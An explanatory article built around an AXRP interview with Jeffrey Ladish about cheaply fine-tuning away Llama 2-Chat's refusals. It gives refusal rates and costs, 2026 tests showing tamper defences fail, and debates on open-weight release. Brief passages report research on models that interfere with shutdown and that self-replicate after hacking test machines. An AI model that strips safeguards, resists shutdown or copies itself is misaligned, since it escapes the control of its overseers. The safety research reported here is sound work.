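# Jeffrey Ladish on AXRP: removing safety fine-tuning and securing model weights

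## What is the interview about, and what does a listener need to know first?

*AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, released on 30 April 2024, is episode 30 of AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Its host, Daniel Filan, interviews people who study the dangers of advanced AI. Ladish directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do in hacking and deception. Much of the conversation is about how easily someone who has a copy of the model behind a chatbot can remove the training that makes it refuse to help with a crime. Specialists took this for granted, but in Ladish's experience most other people had never heard it.

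Filan and Ladish start with two papers in which Ladish's group removed the safety fine-tuning from a model whose weights Meta had made public. They then discuss whether such a model helps a criminal more than a search engine does, and how well companies protect the models they don't release. Later they talk about phishing, AI systems that might try to escape from the companies running them, and when governments should step in.

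Ladish's background is in computer security. He helped build Anthropic's information security program through his consulting company, Gordian, according to the Foresight Institute's profile of him. He told Filan that the security team had two people when he joined and had since grown to 30. Before his work at Anthropic, he spent a year or two on biosecurity policy at Stanford. He also mentors in the MATS program, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers. Two of his MATS scholars in the summer of 2023, Simon Lermen and Pranav Gade, led the experiments discussed at the start of the interview.

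Ladish is not neutral on either of the interview's main subjects. When an earlier Meta model leaked in March 2023, he criticised its release on Twitter, and The Verge quoted him in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). When he discusses company security, he is judging a former employer, Anthropic, and he says he knows more people there than at its competitors.

### Weights, and how people change them

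A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces in reply to any input. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced a model in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Anyone who has the file and hardware large enough to hold it can run the model and alter its weights.

The weights get their values from training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages of text, and a computer adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Meta trained the two larger LLaMA models on 1.4 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. It hasn't been trained to refuse anything.

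Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. Companies use it to turn a base model into an assistant that follows instructions, and they use safety fine-tuning to make the assistant decline harmful requests. Meta did both for Llama 2-Chat, the model at the centre of the interview. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, describe three steps in its safety training:

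1. People wrote demonstrations of safe answers, and Meta trained the model to imitate them.
2. Meta then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot's weights are then pushed towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Here Meta trained a separate reward model for safety.
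3. Finally, Meta generated answers to prompts that carried a reminder such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", and fine-tuned the model on those answers, so that it would give the safer reply without the reminder.

Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining. Gade and colleagues estimated that pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 cost about $553,000, based on Meta's figure of 368,640 hours of processor time and a price of $1.50 an hour. Removing the model's safety training cost them less than $200, so the pretraining cost more than 2,700 times as much. Pretraining provides most of what makes the model useful, and anyone who later gets the weights doesn't have to pay for it again.

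The second Palisade paper used an even cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Filan describes it as approximating the model with something that has fewer parameters and then fine-tuning that, and Ladish says this is roughly his understanding too. The description is close, but LoRA keeps all the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, rather than replacing the model with an approximation.

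A model keeps most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. Take one of these, $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in it. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices: $B$, which has $d$ rows but only $r$ columns, and $A$, which has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Their product has the same shape as $W$, and the fine-tuned model uses the sum

$$W' = W + BA.$$

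The saving comes from keeping $r$ small. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 8$, the matrices $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 between them, about 0.4% as many. LoRA approximates only the *change* to the model. $BA$ can express only fairly simple adjustments to $W$, but these are enough for many purposes. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish combined LoRA with quantization, which stores the fixed weights at lower precision to save memory. This let them fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model with a single graphics processor.

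### Using a model and having it

Most people who use a language model never have a copy of its weights. They send requests through a website or app to a company's servers, which send back the answers. This lets the company put checks around the model. It can screen requests and answers with anything from a list of forbidden words to a second language model. It can close the account of a customer who keeps asking for malware. If someone finds a trick that gets past the model's refusals, the company can change the model for everyone the same day.

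None of this works on a downloaded copy. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on a machine the developer has no access to. People often call such models "open source", though the download need not include the training data or the code needed to rebuild the model. As Gade and colleagues point out, the only safeguard that comes with the downloaded weights is the safety fine-tuning. A licence may forbid misuse, but it cannot technically prevent it.

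A developer also can't take a release back, because removing the file from its own site doesn't remove the copies other people have already downloaded. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley made this point in a June 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which Blumenthal's office published. They wrote that a centralized model can adapt to abuse, while one released to the public "will always be available to bad actors".

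### From the LLaMA leak to Llama 2

The senators were writing about the first LLaMA, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023 under a noncommercial licence. Meta offered the weights only to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and approved access case by case. Ladish remembers the weights leaking within a couple of weeks, but it took only one. On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, a file-sharing method in which downloaders pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

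A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*) that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told the same outlet that he thought the outcome was worse than either full release or none, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who went looking for it. Both Ladish and the senators considered the leak foreseeable. Ladish reasoned that if thousands of researchers get a file, one of them will probably pass it on. The senators complained in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal.

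The leaked LLaMA model was an obvious one for Ladish's MATS scholars to experiment on that summer, but Meta had released it only as a base model, so it had no refusals to remove. The group began instead with Alpaca, a version that a Stanford team had fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse some harmful ones. They wanted to find out whether they could remove the refusals and keep the instruction-following. Ladish says most people in the field would have guessed yes, but as far as he knew nobody had tried it.

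A few weeks in, Meta released Llama 2, and Ladish recalls thinking, "I know what we're doing now." Critics could have dismissed success against Alpaca by saying that a small academic project had never put much work into its safeguards, but Meta had put extensive work into Llama 2-Chat's. For the first of the three training steps alone, according to Gade and colleagues, Meta hired more than 350 people and gathered thousands of demonstrations, with repeated rounds of adversarial testing over several months. On a set of 2,000 prompts written to provoke bad answers, human reviewers found significantly fewer violations from Llama 2-Chat than from several other open models or from ChatGPT. Ladish thought Meta had done "a pretty decent job". This time Meta was also releasing the weights to the public on purpose, so the experiment bore directly on a decision a large company had just made.

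### What Palisade wants to show

Ladish says the result was meant for people outside the field. He wanted everyone to know a basic property of these systems, and he told Filan he was still surprised by how few did. Policymakers who saw the altered model, named BadLlama, asked whether someone could really just remove the guardrails for so little money. Acquaintances of the group showed the work to people in Congress and the White House. Tristan Harris, a well-known technology critic, brought it up with Zuckerberg at a Senate forum on AI.

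Ladish wants Palisade Research to make AI capabilities and their risks "legible", meaning plain enough that legislators, journalists and people who work on farms can argue about them. He thinks the decision whether and when to build machines more capable than humans belongs to all of them. He also thinks abstract arguments about superintelligence have not helped most people much, while someone who has watched an AI system deceive a person, and has also seen where it fails, has something to reason from. Palisade promised "concrete demonstrations of dangerous capabilities" for the same purpose in an early hiring notice.

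A demonstration of this kind usually tests a model together with its scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives it tools, breaks a task into steps and keeps it on course. Ladish thinks scaffolding can change the result a good deal, and that the next models may need very little of it to do what today's models manage only with elaborate scaffolding. The demonstrations are therefore partly a forecast, and a viewer can easily mistake the results of weeks of engineering for the model's unaided ability.

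In early 2024 Palisade was working on automated phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up information or access) and on AI systems that hire people for odd jobs. One system had paid a worker on the gig-work site Taskrabbit to deliver balloons and another to deliver greeting cards. Ladish did not think this was dangerous at the time, but he expected it to surprise people.

The work Palisade lists for 2025 and early 2026 is mostly experiments on hacking by AI agents and on models that interfere with attempts to shut them down. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper by Air, Volkov and colleagues including Ladish, showed open-weight models breaking into deliberately vulnerable test machines and setting up working copies of themselves there. Outside experts interviewed for the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer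 purely theoretical,' study finds* were less worried about models spreading by themselves than about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks.

### The two claims

Ladish first claims that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals and keep its abilities. He supports this with experiments that other people with the same weights can repeat.

His second claim is that "AI companies are not on track to secure model weights," which was also the title of a talk he gave at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. He means the companies with the most capable models, which keep their weights private, and he is mainly concerned about theft by the best-resourced states. He relies on his time in the industry, conversations with people at the companies, and a report by the research institute RAND that grades security by the kind of attacker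 it can stop. He admits that this evidence is harder to check. A company that has had no visible break-in may be secure, or nobody capable may have tried yet, or someone may have succeeded without leaving a trace.

If Ladish is right that safety fine-tuning can be removed for a few hundred dollars, that is much of the reason to secure model weights. Someone who steals the weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open model. The company's filters and account bans stay on its servers, so the thief only has to remove the refusals trained into the model.

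## How easily can safety fine-tuning be removed, and is that still true?

Palisade removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals for less than $200 in 2023. By mid-2024, doing the same to a newer model of the same size cost under $3. Researchers tested a range of defences in 2026, and none withstood a full-strength attempt. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better, but someone who has the missing data can undo this for about $100 or less.

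### The two experiments of 2023

Gade and colleagues used the 13-billion-weight (13B) version of Llama 2-Chat, and Lermen and colleagues used all three sizes, up to 70B. Both groups trained the models a little further on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then counted how often the models still refused.

They used two sets of test requests. AdvBench, which other researchers had published, contains 520 harmful instructions. Palisade wrote the second set, RefusalBench, with 783 questions in seven categories: weapons, cybercrime, harassment, hate speech, homicide, other illegal activities and misinformation. (In the interview Ladish remembered five categories.)

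| Model and test | Original refused | Altered model refused |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, AdvBench | 99.03% | 2.11% |
| 70B, AdvBench | nearly all | 5 of 520 |
| 70B, RefusalBench, first version of the paper | 618 of 783 | 3 of 783 (4 by human reading) |
| 70B, RefusalBench, revised version | 744 of 783 | 5 of 783 |

The altered 13B model, BadLlama, refused 11 AdvBench requests on the first attempt. With three attempts at each request, it refused none, while the original still refused 98.65%. Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple prompting trick that avoids some refusals without changing the weights. With this trick, the original models refused between 30% and 50% of AdvBench requests, and the altered ones refused none.

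The altered models kept their abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, the 70B model scored 0.62 before the change and 0.63 after it. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the most likely ending to a passage, it scored 0.82 before and 0.83 after. Differences that small are probably noise. BadLlama did slightly worse than the original on most of eight such tests.

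In the revised version of their paper, Lermen and colleagues changed the 70B model's reported refusal rate from "below 1%" to "about 1%". They also added Mixtral, a model from another developer. It lost its refusals in the same way, and its score on each ability test fell by less than one point, so the result did not depend on anything peculiar to Meta's training.

### Willing answers and useful ones

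A fall from 99% to 2% is too large for any flaw in the counting to explain, but the exact figures are less reliable. In most of these tests, a program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot fulfill your request", so it would miss refusals worded differently. This hardly mattered for the altered 70B model, since a person who read all 783 answers found only one more refusal. The original model's count is less certain. It rose from 618 to 744 between the two versions of the paper, even though the model and the number of questions stayed the same, most likely because the group changed how it detected refusals.

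Many of the requests are also variations of one another. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 ask how to build a bomb, and few concern biological weapons or other large-scale harms. RefusalBench covers more topics, but OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote most of it by producing about ten variants of each question the researchers supplied, so the 783 questions come from roughly 80 ideas.

The researchers also wrote the training examples and the test themselves, which could make the result look stronger than it is. For the revised paper, they added 103 questions about copyright, a subject not in the training examples, and the refusal rate over the whole set rose only to 1.9%. This is some evidence that the change carries over to new subjects, though many of the copyright questions were fairly harmless and the original model might have answered them anyway.

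A model can also agree to help and then give a useless answer, or answer a milder question than the one it got. To catch this, Gade and colleagues hired three contractors to judge the RefusalBench answers without knowing which model had written them. The contractors found that BadLlama followed about 99.5% of instructions in most categories and 90% in hate speech. Another evaluator scored each answer 0 for completely unhelpful, 0.5 for moderately helpful or 1 for very helpful. BadLlama's averages were between 0.5 and 1, while the original model's were at the bottom of the scale.

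The same contractors judged WizardLM-uncensored, a publicly available version of Llama 2 that other developers had trained without guardrails. It followed 60% to 80% of the instructions and was moderately helpful. The model made by reversing Meta's careful safety training therefore followed more instructions and was more helpful than WizardLM-uncensored.

These are one person's ratings of how helpful an answer looks, and an answer can look helpful and be wrong. Ladish told Filan that BadLlama would answer anything but was "just not that smart", and so not much help for many purposes. The argument over open release includes the separate question of whether the model gives criminals anything they couldn't get from a search engine.

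### What it costs

Meta reported 3,311,616 hours of processor time for pretraining the whole Llama 2 family, which comes to $4,967,424 at the $1.50 an hour that Gade and colleagues use. That is about 25,000 times the $200 cost of removing the safety training, but it covers several models, while the $200 covers altering only one. The ratio for the 13B model alone, more than 2,700 to 1, is the fairer comparison. These figures exclude wages, where the gap may be just as striking, since BadLlama has four authors and Meta hired hundreds of people for its safety training.

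Gade and colleagues cite two other papers from October 2023 that used even less data. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on ten chosen examples, after which it gave a harmful response to half of the test prompts when allowed ten tries at each. Ladish was probably thinking of this paper when he told Filan about one that used five examples. Yang and colleagues used 100 examples and got harmful answers to 98.5% of 200 test questions from the 7B model and 99.5% from the 13B. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken its safety training.

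The price then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) put it at under 50 cents for the 8B version of Llama 3, Meta's next model, and under $2.50 for the 70B version. It also describes processor time falling from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. At these prices, cost is no longer a barrier. Most people don't need to do the work themselves, because one person can do it and share the modified model.

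### Whether to publish

Palisade's researchers considered who else might use their work, so Lermen and colleagues kept the altered weights inside the research group and withheld the training data and exact methods, though they offered to share RefusalBench on request. They judged that the basic idea, the cost and the results were enough to make their point, but conceded that publishing these might still inspire imitators.

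Some readers in the online discussion that followed thought even this went too far. One had found the same weakness in private projects but kept quiet, believing it wrong to publicise a safety problem without offering a fix. Another belonged to a team that planned to take its results privately to politicians. The reply in defence of publication was that somebody had to show plainly that cheap fine-tuning can undo current safety training, whether or not more robust training is possible. A sceptic thought both sides were exaggerating, since recipes for drugs and explosives are easier to find with a search engine. One reader wanted more disclosure, because safety researchers would benefit from a better test than AdvBench.

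The secrecy probably achieved little. Filan counted at least three papers in October 2023 doing "basically the same thing", and by the time of the interview Ladish was comfortable outlining the approach because so many others had published theirs. For the same reason, Palisade's paper probably didn't reveal much.

### Defences tested in 2026

Llama 2 is an old model, and researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. Until recently these defences were hard to compare, because each group chose which attacks to test its own defence against. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal workings that can weaken its safeguards. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one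 Llama model with an added defence.

For each pairing of model and attack, a program tried 40 variations and kept the most damaging one that left the model with at least nine-tenths of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, one Qwen model reached a high harmfulness score but its accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, which would make it little use to anyone, including a criminal. Hossain and colleagues scored harm from 0 to 1, based on how specific and convincing the answers were as well as the model's willingness to give them.

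All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attacks. The undefended ones with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The attacks didn't account for all of that, since one Mistral model scored 0.64 before it was attacked. In smaller trials on larger models, a 32B model reached 0.88 and a 70B model reached 0.93, so size gave no protection in that range. The biggest open-weight models of late 2026 are about forty times larger still, and altering one would take far more hardware.

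The defences did poorly when Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven of them and applied each to three models. Four left the average harm score from deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two assistant models. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities and still failed to stop the attacks. The seventh, TAR, lowered one model's harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. TAR's developers had released a defended model that did somewhat better, but it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

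One defence cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack. This may help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, where it can limit what they do, but it doesn't help with downloaded weights.

### Why refusals come off so easily

Ladish's explanation is that, in pretraining, the base model learns from countless examples of people doing "all sorts of nasty stuff". Safety fine-tuning trains it not to produce such text in certain circumstances, but what it learned is still in the weights. Training on a few examples of the opposite behaviour is then enough to bring the old behaviour back. He told Filan that he had no good account of the mechanism.

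Filan asked why Meta needed so many people and months to train in refusal if it is such a shallow behaviour. He thought it should also be easy to train in, since the model only has to learn one simple habit and doesn't have to forget anything. Ladish replied that refusal may be shallow "over a pretty large surface area". A model that has learned to refuse in English may answer the same question in Swahili, or when someone spells it out in pictures made of keyboard characters. The trainers have to cover all of these cases, and they never fully succeed.

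Training a model to refuse every request would probably be cheap. Meta wanted a model that refuses harmful requests however people phrase them but still helps with harmless requests that resemble them, so it had to teach the model to tell the two apart. Someone removing the refusals doesn't need the model to make that distinction.

Filan also asked whether a user who doesn't know how to build a bomb could train a model only to be rude and then get it to explain bombs. Ladish was confident that this would work, because the training seems to switch off refusal in general rather than teach new skills one by one. He said BadLlama would discuss anthrax even though its training data never mentioned it, but he called this a hypothetical example, so the copyright questions are better evidence.

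TamperBench offers another check on whether safety training only adds refusals on top of what a model learned in pretraining. If so, a safety-trained model and its base model should be about equally harmful after both are tampered with. They roughly were, so very little of what safety training added survived. The safety-trained Qwen models were a little less harmful than their base models (an average of 0.76 against 0.84 for the 4B size), and the Llama ones were slightly more harmful.

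Ladish concludes from this that fine-tuning won't be enough to align an AGI, a system with human-level abilities in all areas. He agreed with Filan's summary of the reasoning, that the training can't have been deeply integrated into how the model thinks if so little work undoes it.

This doesn't follow from the experiments alone. They show that someone can deliberately retrain a model to undo its fine-tuning, but not that the same training would fail in a system nobody is trying to corrupt. Enough training in the opposite direction might reverse almost any trained behaviour, even one that had been perfectly reliable. The jailbreaks are better evidence for Ladish's view, because they make refusals fail without changing the weights. The finding that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally damage safety is also better evidence, since developers keep training their models for new purposes.

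Ladish's narrower worry is better founded. Safeguards can make a system slower or less capable, so a competitor who has obtained someone else's weights would have a reason to remove them, even those meant to keep the system under its owner's control. This argument only requires that removal be cheap.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If Ladish's explanation is right, a model that never learned something dangerous should be much harder to corrupt, because fine-tuning would have nothing to bring back. Developers can try to build such a model by removing dangerous material from the text before training, which is called pretraining data filtering.

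The main test on a language model is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which used a model with 6.9 billion weights. Recovering the lost knowledge took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text. As the explanation predicts, safeguards added after pretraining usually fail much sooner, within a few hundred steps.

The difference in effort is large, though the difference in cost is small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a single run of that length would cost about $50 in processor time, assuming the attacker already has a suitable set of training text and knows how to use it. Filtering gives real protection because the attacker needs that text and expertise. Filan's bomb-maker can strip out refusals without knowing anything about bombs, but he would need a large body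 of text about them to restore filtered knowledge.

For some subjects that text is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on the amino acid sequences of proteins, leaving out those from viruses. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good on all the others, and the gap grew as the models got larger, up to 3 billion weights. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out. This restored almost all of the lost performance and cost between $47 and $79 in the most expensive case.

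Lermen and colleagues had raised a different doubt about filtering, that it can't deal with abilities that serve both good and bad purposes. Hacking is the obvious example, because finding flaws in programs draws on the same skills as writing programs. The Chinese company Moonshot had this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model's ability to break into software kept rising during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot removed security-related data from two of those stages and kept the general coding tasks.

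Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released model solved 81%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the rest came with training that Moonshot kept.

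Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, whose original pretraining the company left unchanged, so this was not a clean test of pretraining filtering. Filtering from the beginning might have had more effect. But a company that wants to sell a model that programs well can't remove its programming ability, and much of the hacking ability appears to come with it.

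## Does this make it dangerous to release model weights?

The danger of a model without refusals depends on what it can help someone do. Llama 2 probably couldn't help a criminal much. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are far better at breaking into computers, so they pose a real danger. There is less evidence about biological weapons, and it is harder to interpret.

Early in the interview, Filan complained that papers about the nasty things language models will help with often leave out the "Can I Google it?" benchmark. If a search engine gives the same answer, a model's refusal doesn't protect anyone. Ladish agreed, saying there is "basically no difference" between finding something on Google in five seconds and getting it from Llama in two.

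### Marginal risk

Ladish then praised a recent Stanford paper whose title he couldn't remember. Filan's episode notes list it as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. Its 25 authors include academics as well as people from Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, all of which have a stake in open release.

The paper's central idea is marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could do without it. For each kind of misuse, Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to name the attackers and their method, describe the risk and defences that existed before the model, show what risk the open model adds, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state their assumptions.

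The obvious experiment is to give two groups the same task, one with the internet and whatever else people normally use, and the other with all of that plus the model. The difference between their results is the model's contribution. Ladish told Filan that RAND was doing this for biological weapons. Palisade planned something similar with hacking contests, comparing people working alone, AI systems working alone, and people using AI.

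Kapoor and colleagues judged six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete, though they said this didn't make the studies wrong. They also analyzed two cases themselves and found considerable marginal risk in one, fake sexual images of real people. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares that model, people with no technical skill can use it. Some of these models run on a phone, and there were already real victims. These images were therefore the best-documented harm from open weights in 2024, although most of the debate was about weapons.

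A strong new open model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine, but very little compared with the open model released three months earlier. If each release is compared only with the one before it, a long run of releases could each look harmless and still add up to a large change. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including closed models, whose safeguards also fail sometimes. Their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks, so they don't offer it as a complete way to decide about a release.

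### Hacking

Ladish was most confident about hacking. Filan asked whether someone making ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, needs much more than a laptop. Ladish said no: "Knowledge is the whole thing." The attacker has to know where a program's flaw is, write code to exploit it, and move from the first machine to the rest of the network, all of which happens on computers. Experiments take few resources and give quick feedback, so he expected AI to advance faster in hacking than in biology. The motive is clear, since ransomware is already a big industry.

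Ladish thought AI mostly made phishing cheaper. Palisade was building a tool that gathers public information about a person and uses it to write a tailored message. Ladish said he could have done the same work himself, only more slowly, but voice cloning gave him an ability he hadn't had. Lower costs also matter because they let a criminal target many more people.

Kapoor and colleagues were less worried. In their second worked case, automated searches for software flaws, they rated the marginal risk as low. Attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find flaws first, and there was no evidence yet of criminals succeeding with open models. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

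Those conditions look shakier now. Even after Moonshot's cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, solved most of the company's hacking tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls its hacking abilities unprecedented and dates a marked shift in US policy debate to the announcement. In October, Epoch AI (2026) found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). At that pace, a hacking ability that a closed model first shows in April would be available for download by November.

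Defenders still have better tools, by about half a year, but Ladish doubted whether they could act on what the tools find. He told Filan that in his first job as a security engineer, he helped scan thousands of computers for known flaws that already had fixes. Someone still had to install each fix, and in a big company a new version of one program can break another. He expected Google and Apple to cope well because they have automated much of this work. Makers of cheap internet-connected devices mostly haven't, and he thought they were "going to get wrecked." A half-year lead doesn't help a device whose owner never installs updates, though it is plenty of time for a phone that updates itself.

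Closed models can also be misused. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed, closed the accounts and warned the victims. No developer could have done any of that if the group had been running a downloaded model on its own machines. This is the strongest reason to think that releasing a capable hacking model adds risk even when a similar closed model is already on sale.

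### Biological attack

Ladish, who had worked on biosecurity policy, called bioterrorism "a weird kind of threat." He thought that plenty of people have the skill to carry out an attack, and that attacks are rare mainly because hardly any of those people want to kill large numbers of strangers. A language model could give the skill to people who already have the intent. He suggested that models combined with other tools might multiply the number of capable people by ten, which "might be a big deal." He gave the figure as an illustration and offered no evidence for it.

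It is hard to tell from past attacks how much skill matters, because there have been so few attempts. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and highly educated recruits. Ladish told Filan that he would have predicted far more deaths from a group with those resources. Filan's impression was that the attacks could easily have been much worse, since some attackers lost their nerve and somebody happened to find another chemical device in time. Such attacks may be rare because they are difficult or because almost nobody tries.

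Kapoor and colleagues cite two early experiments from 2024, one of them RAND's, in which language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, and that intervening at later steps may be more useful.

A larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), has since tested laboratory work itself. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. So few people finished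 that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

There is also reason to expect the danger to grow as models get larger. For *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. They measured each model's dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities with its safeguards in place and after removing them. The difference was greater in larger models. A small model has little dangerous knowledge, so removing its refusals reveals little. However, these tests measured what the models know, and the laboratory trial suggests that good answers may not turn a beginner into a competent biologist.

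### Harris and Zuckerberg

The argument over search engines came up at a closed US Senate meeting on AI on 13 September 2023, before Palisade had published either of its papers. Senator Chuck Schumer hosted the meeting for senators, technology executives and advocates. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that his team had removed the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours' work, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. Two people familiar with the meeting described the exchange to The Washington Post. Ladish says Harris was talking about Palisade's work, although the cost Palisade published was under $200.

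People who were there disagree about who came off better. One senator recalled the exchange as one of the few moments that got the room's attention. Benzinga later described what appears to be the same exchange as a victory for Zuckerberg that left people laughing, and quoted an anonymous official who said it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be."

On Llama 2, Zuckerberg had the better argument. The model learned mostly from public text. If accurate instructions were common in that text, a determined person could find them without Llama, and if they were rare, the model's version was probably wrong. A frightening answer alone doesn't show which is true. Harris's side can fairly reply that a model saves its user the trouble of collecting scattered information and judging which sources to believe, and that this could matter to someone who isn't very capable, but nobody had measured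 how much.

Ladish conceded the point about Llama 2 when he told Filan the story: "Yep, that's true, but can we talk about future systems?" He thinks people focus on what current models can do and put off deciding where the limits should be.

### Systems beyond control

Ladish's larger complaint is that studies of misuse leave out "the most important part." He told Filan that if companies keep releasing the weights of increasingly capable models, somebody may eventually use them to build an AGI, or a system that can improve itself, and then lose control of it. The builder might use the released model as a component or study it to learn how to make a better one. He thinks even people who worry about this tend to talk about criminals instead, because that threat is easier to explain.

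He said the Stanford paper didn't mention the subject at all, which was slightly unfair. Kapoor and colleagues mention "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote, where they say they won't consider them. He was right that they don't ask whether open release speeds up the development of such systems.

Ladish also saw the main problem with his own scenario. If someone builds an AGI from released weights, he asked, "why didn't the frontier labs make AGI first?" He had no ready answer and said this made the conversation much less straightforward than one about bioterrorists.

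The gap between open and closed models makes his question harder to avoid. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores in December that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. As long as open models are behind, any dangerous ability will normally appear first in a leading company's closed model, rather than through a release of weights.

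The scenario makes more sense if the leading companies have decided to stop. When discussing theft with Filan, Ladish described how a company might have a very powerful model and choose not to make it stronger until it knew how to make it safe, while someone with a stolen copy of its code kept going. Open release could have the same effect without any theft. If the open developers are three months behind and don't stop too, the company's caution gives the world about three more months.

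However, developers also need processors, training data and skilled people to turn weights into a stronger system. Moonshot had all of these when it made Kimi K3 far better at hacking without redoing the pretraining. A government or a large rival company could do something similar with downloaded weights, but a lone criminal couldn't.

Ladish's argument is therefore a good one against promising to release every future model regardless of what it can do, but a weak one against any single release today.

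### The case for open release

Zuckerberg didn't make that promise. In his prepared text for the Senate meeting, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), he said "we're not zealots about this" and that Meta also keeps some of its work closed. He gave four reasons for releasing models like Llama 2: American companies should set the technical standard that the world uses; Meta could build safeguards into its models; open software is generally safer because more people can look for problems and share the fixes; and wide access helps people and businesses compete.

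His second and third reasons are weak when the danger is deliberate misuse. The safeguards he listed include fine-tuning, which people can remove, and cloud providers' filters, which a criminal can avoid by running the model elsewhere. Openness helps people find flaws in a model, as it does with ordinary software, but an attacker who prefers the flawed version can keep using it.

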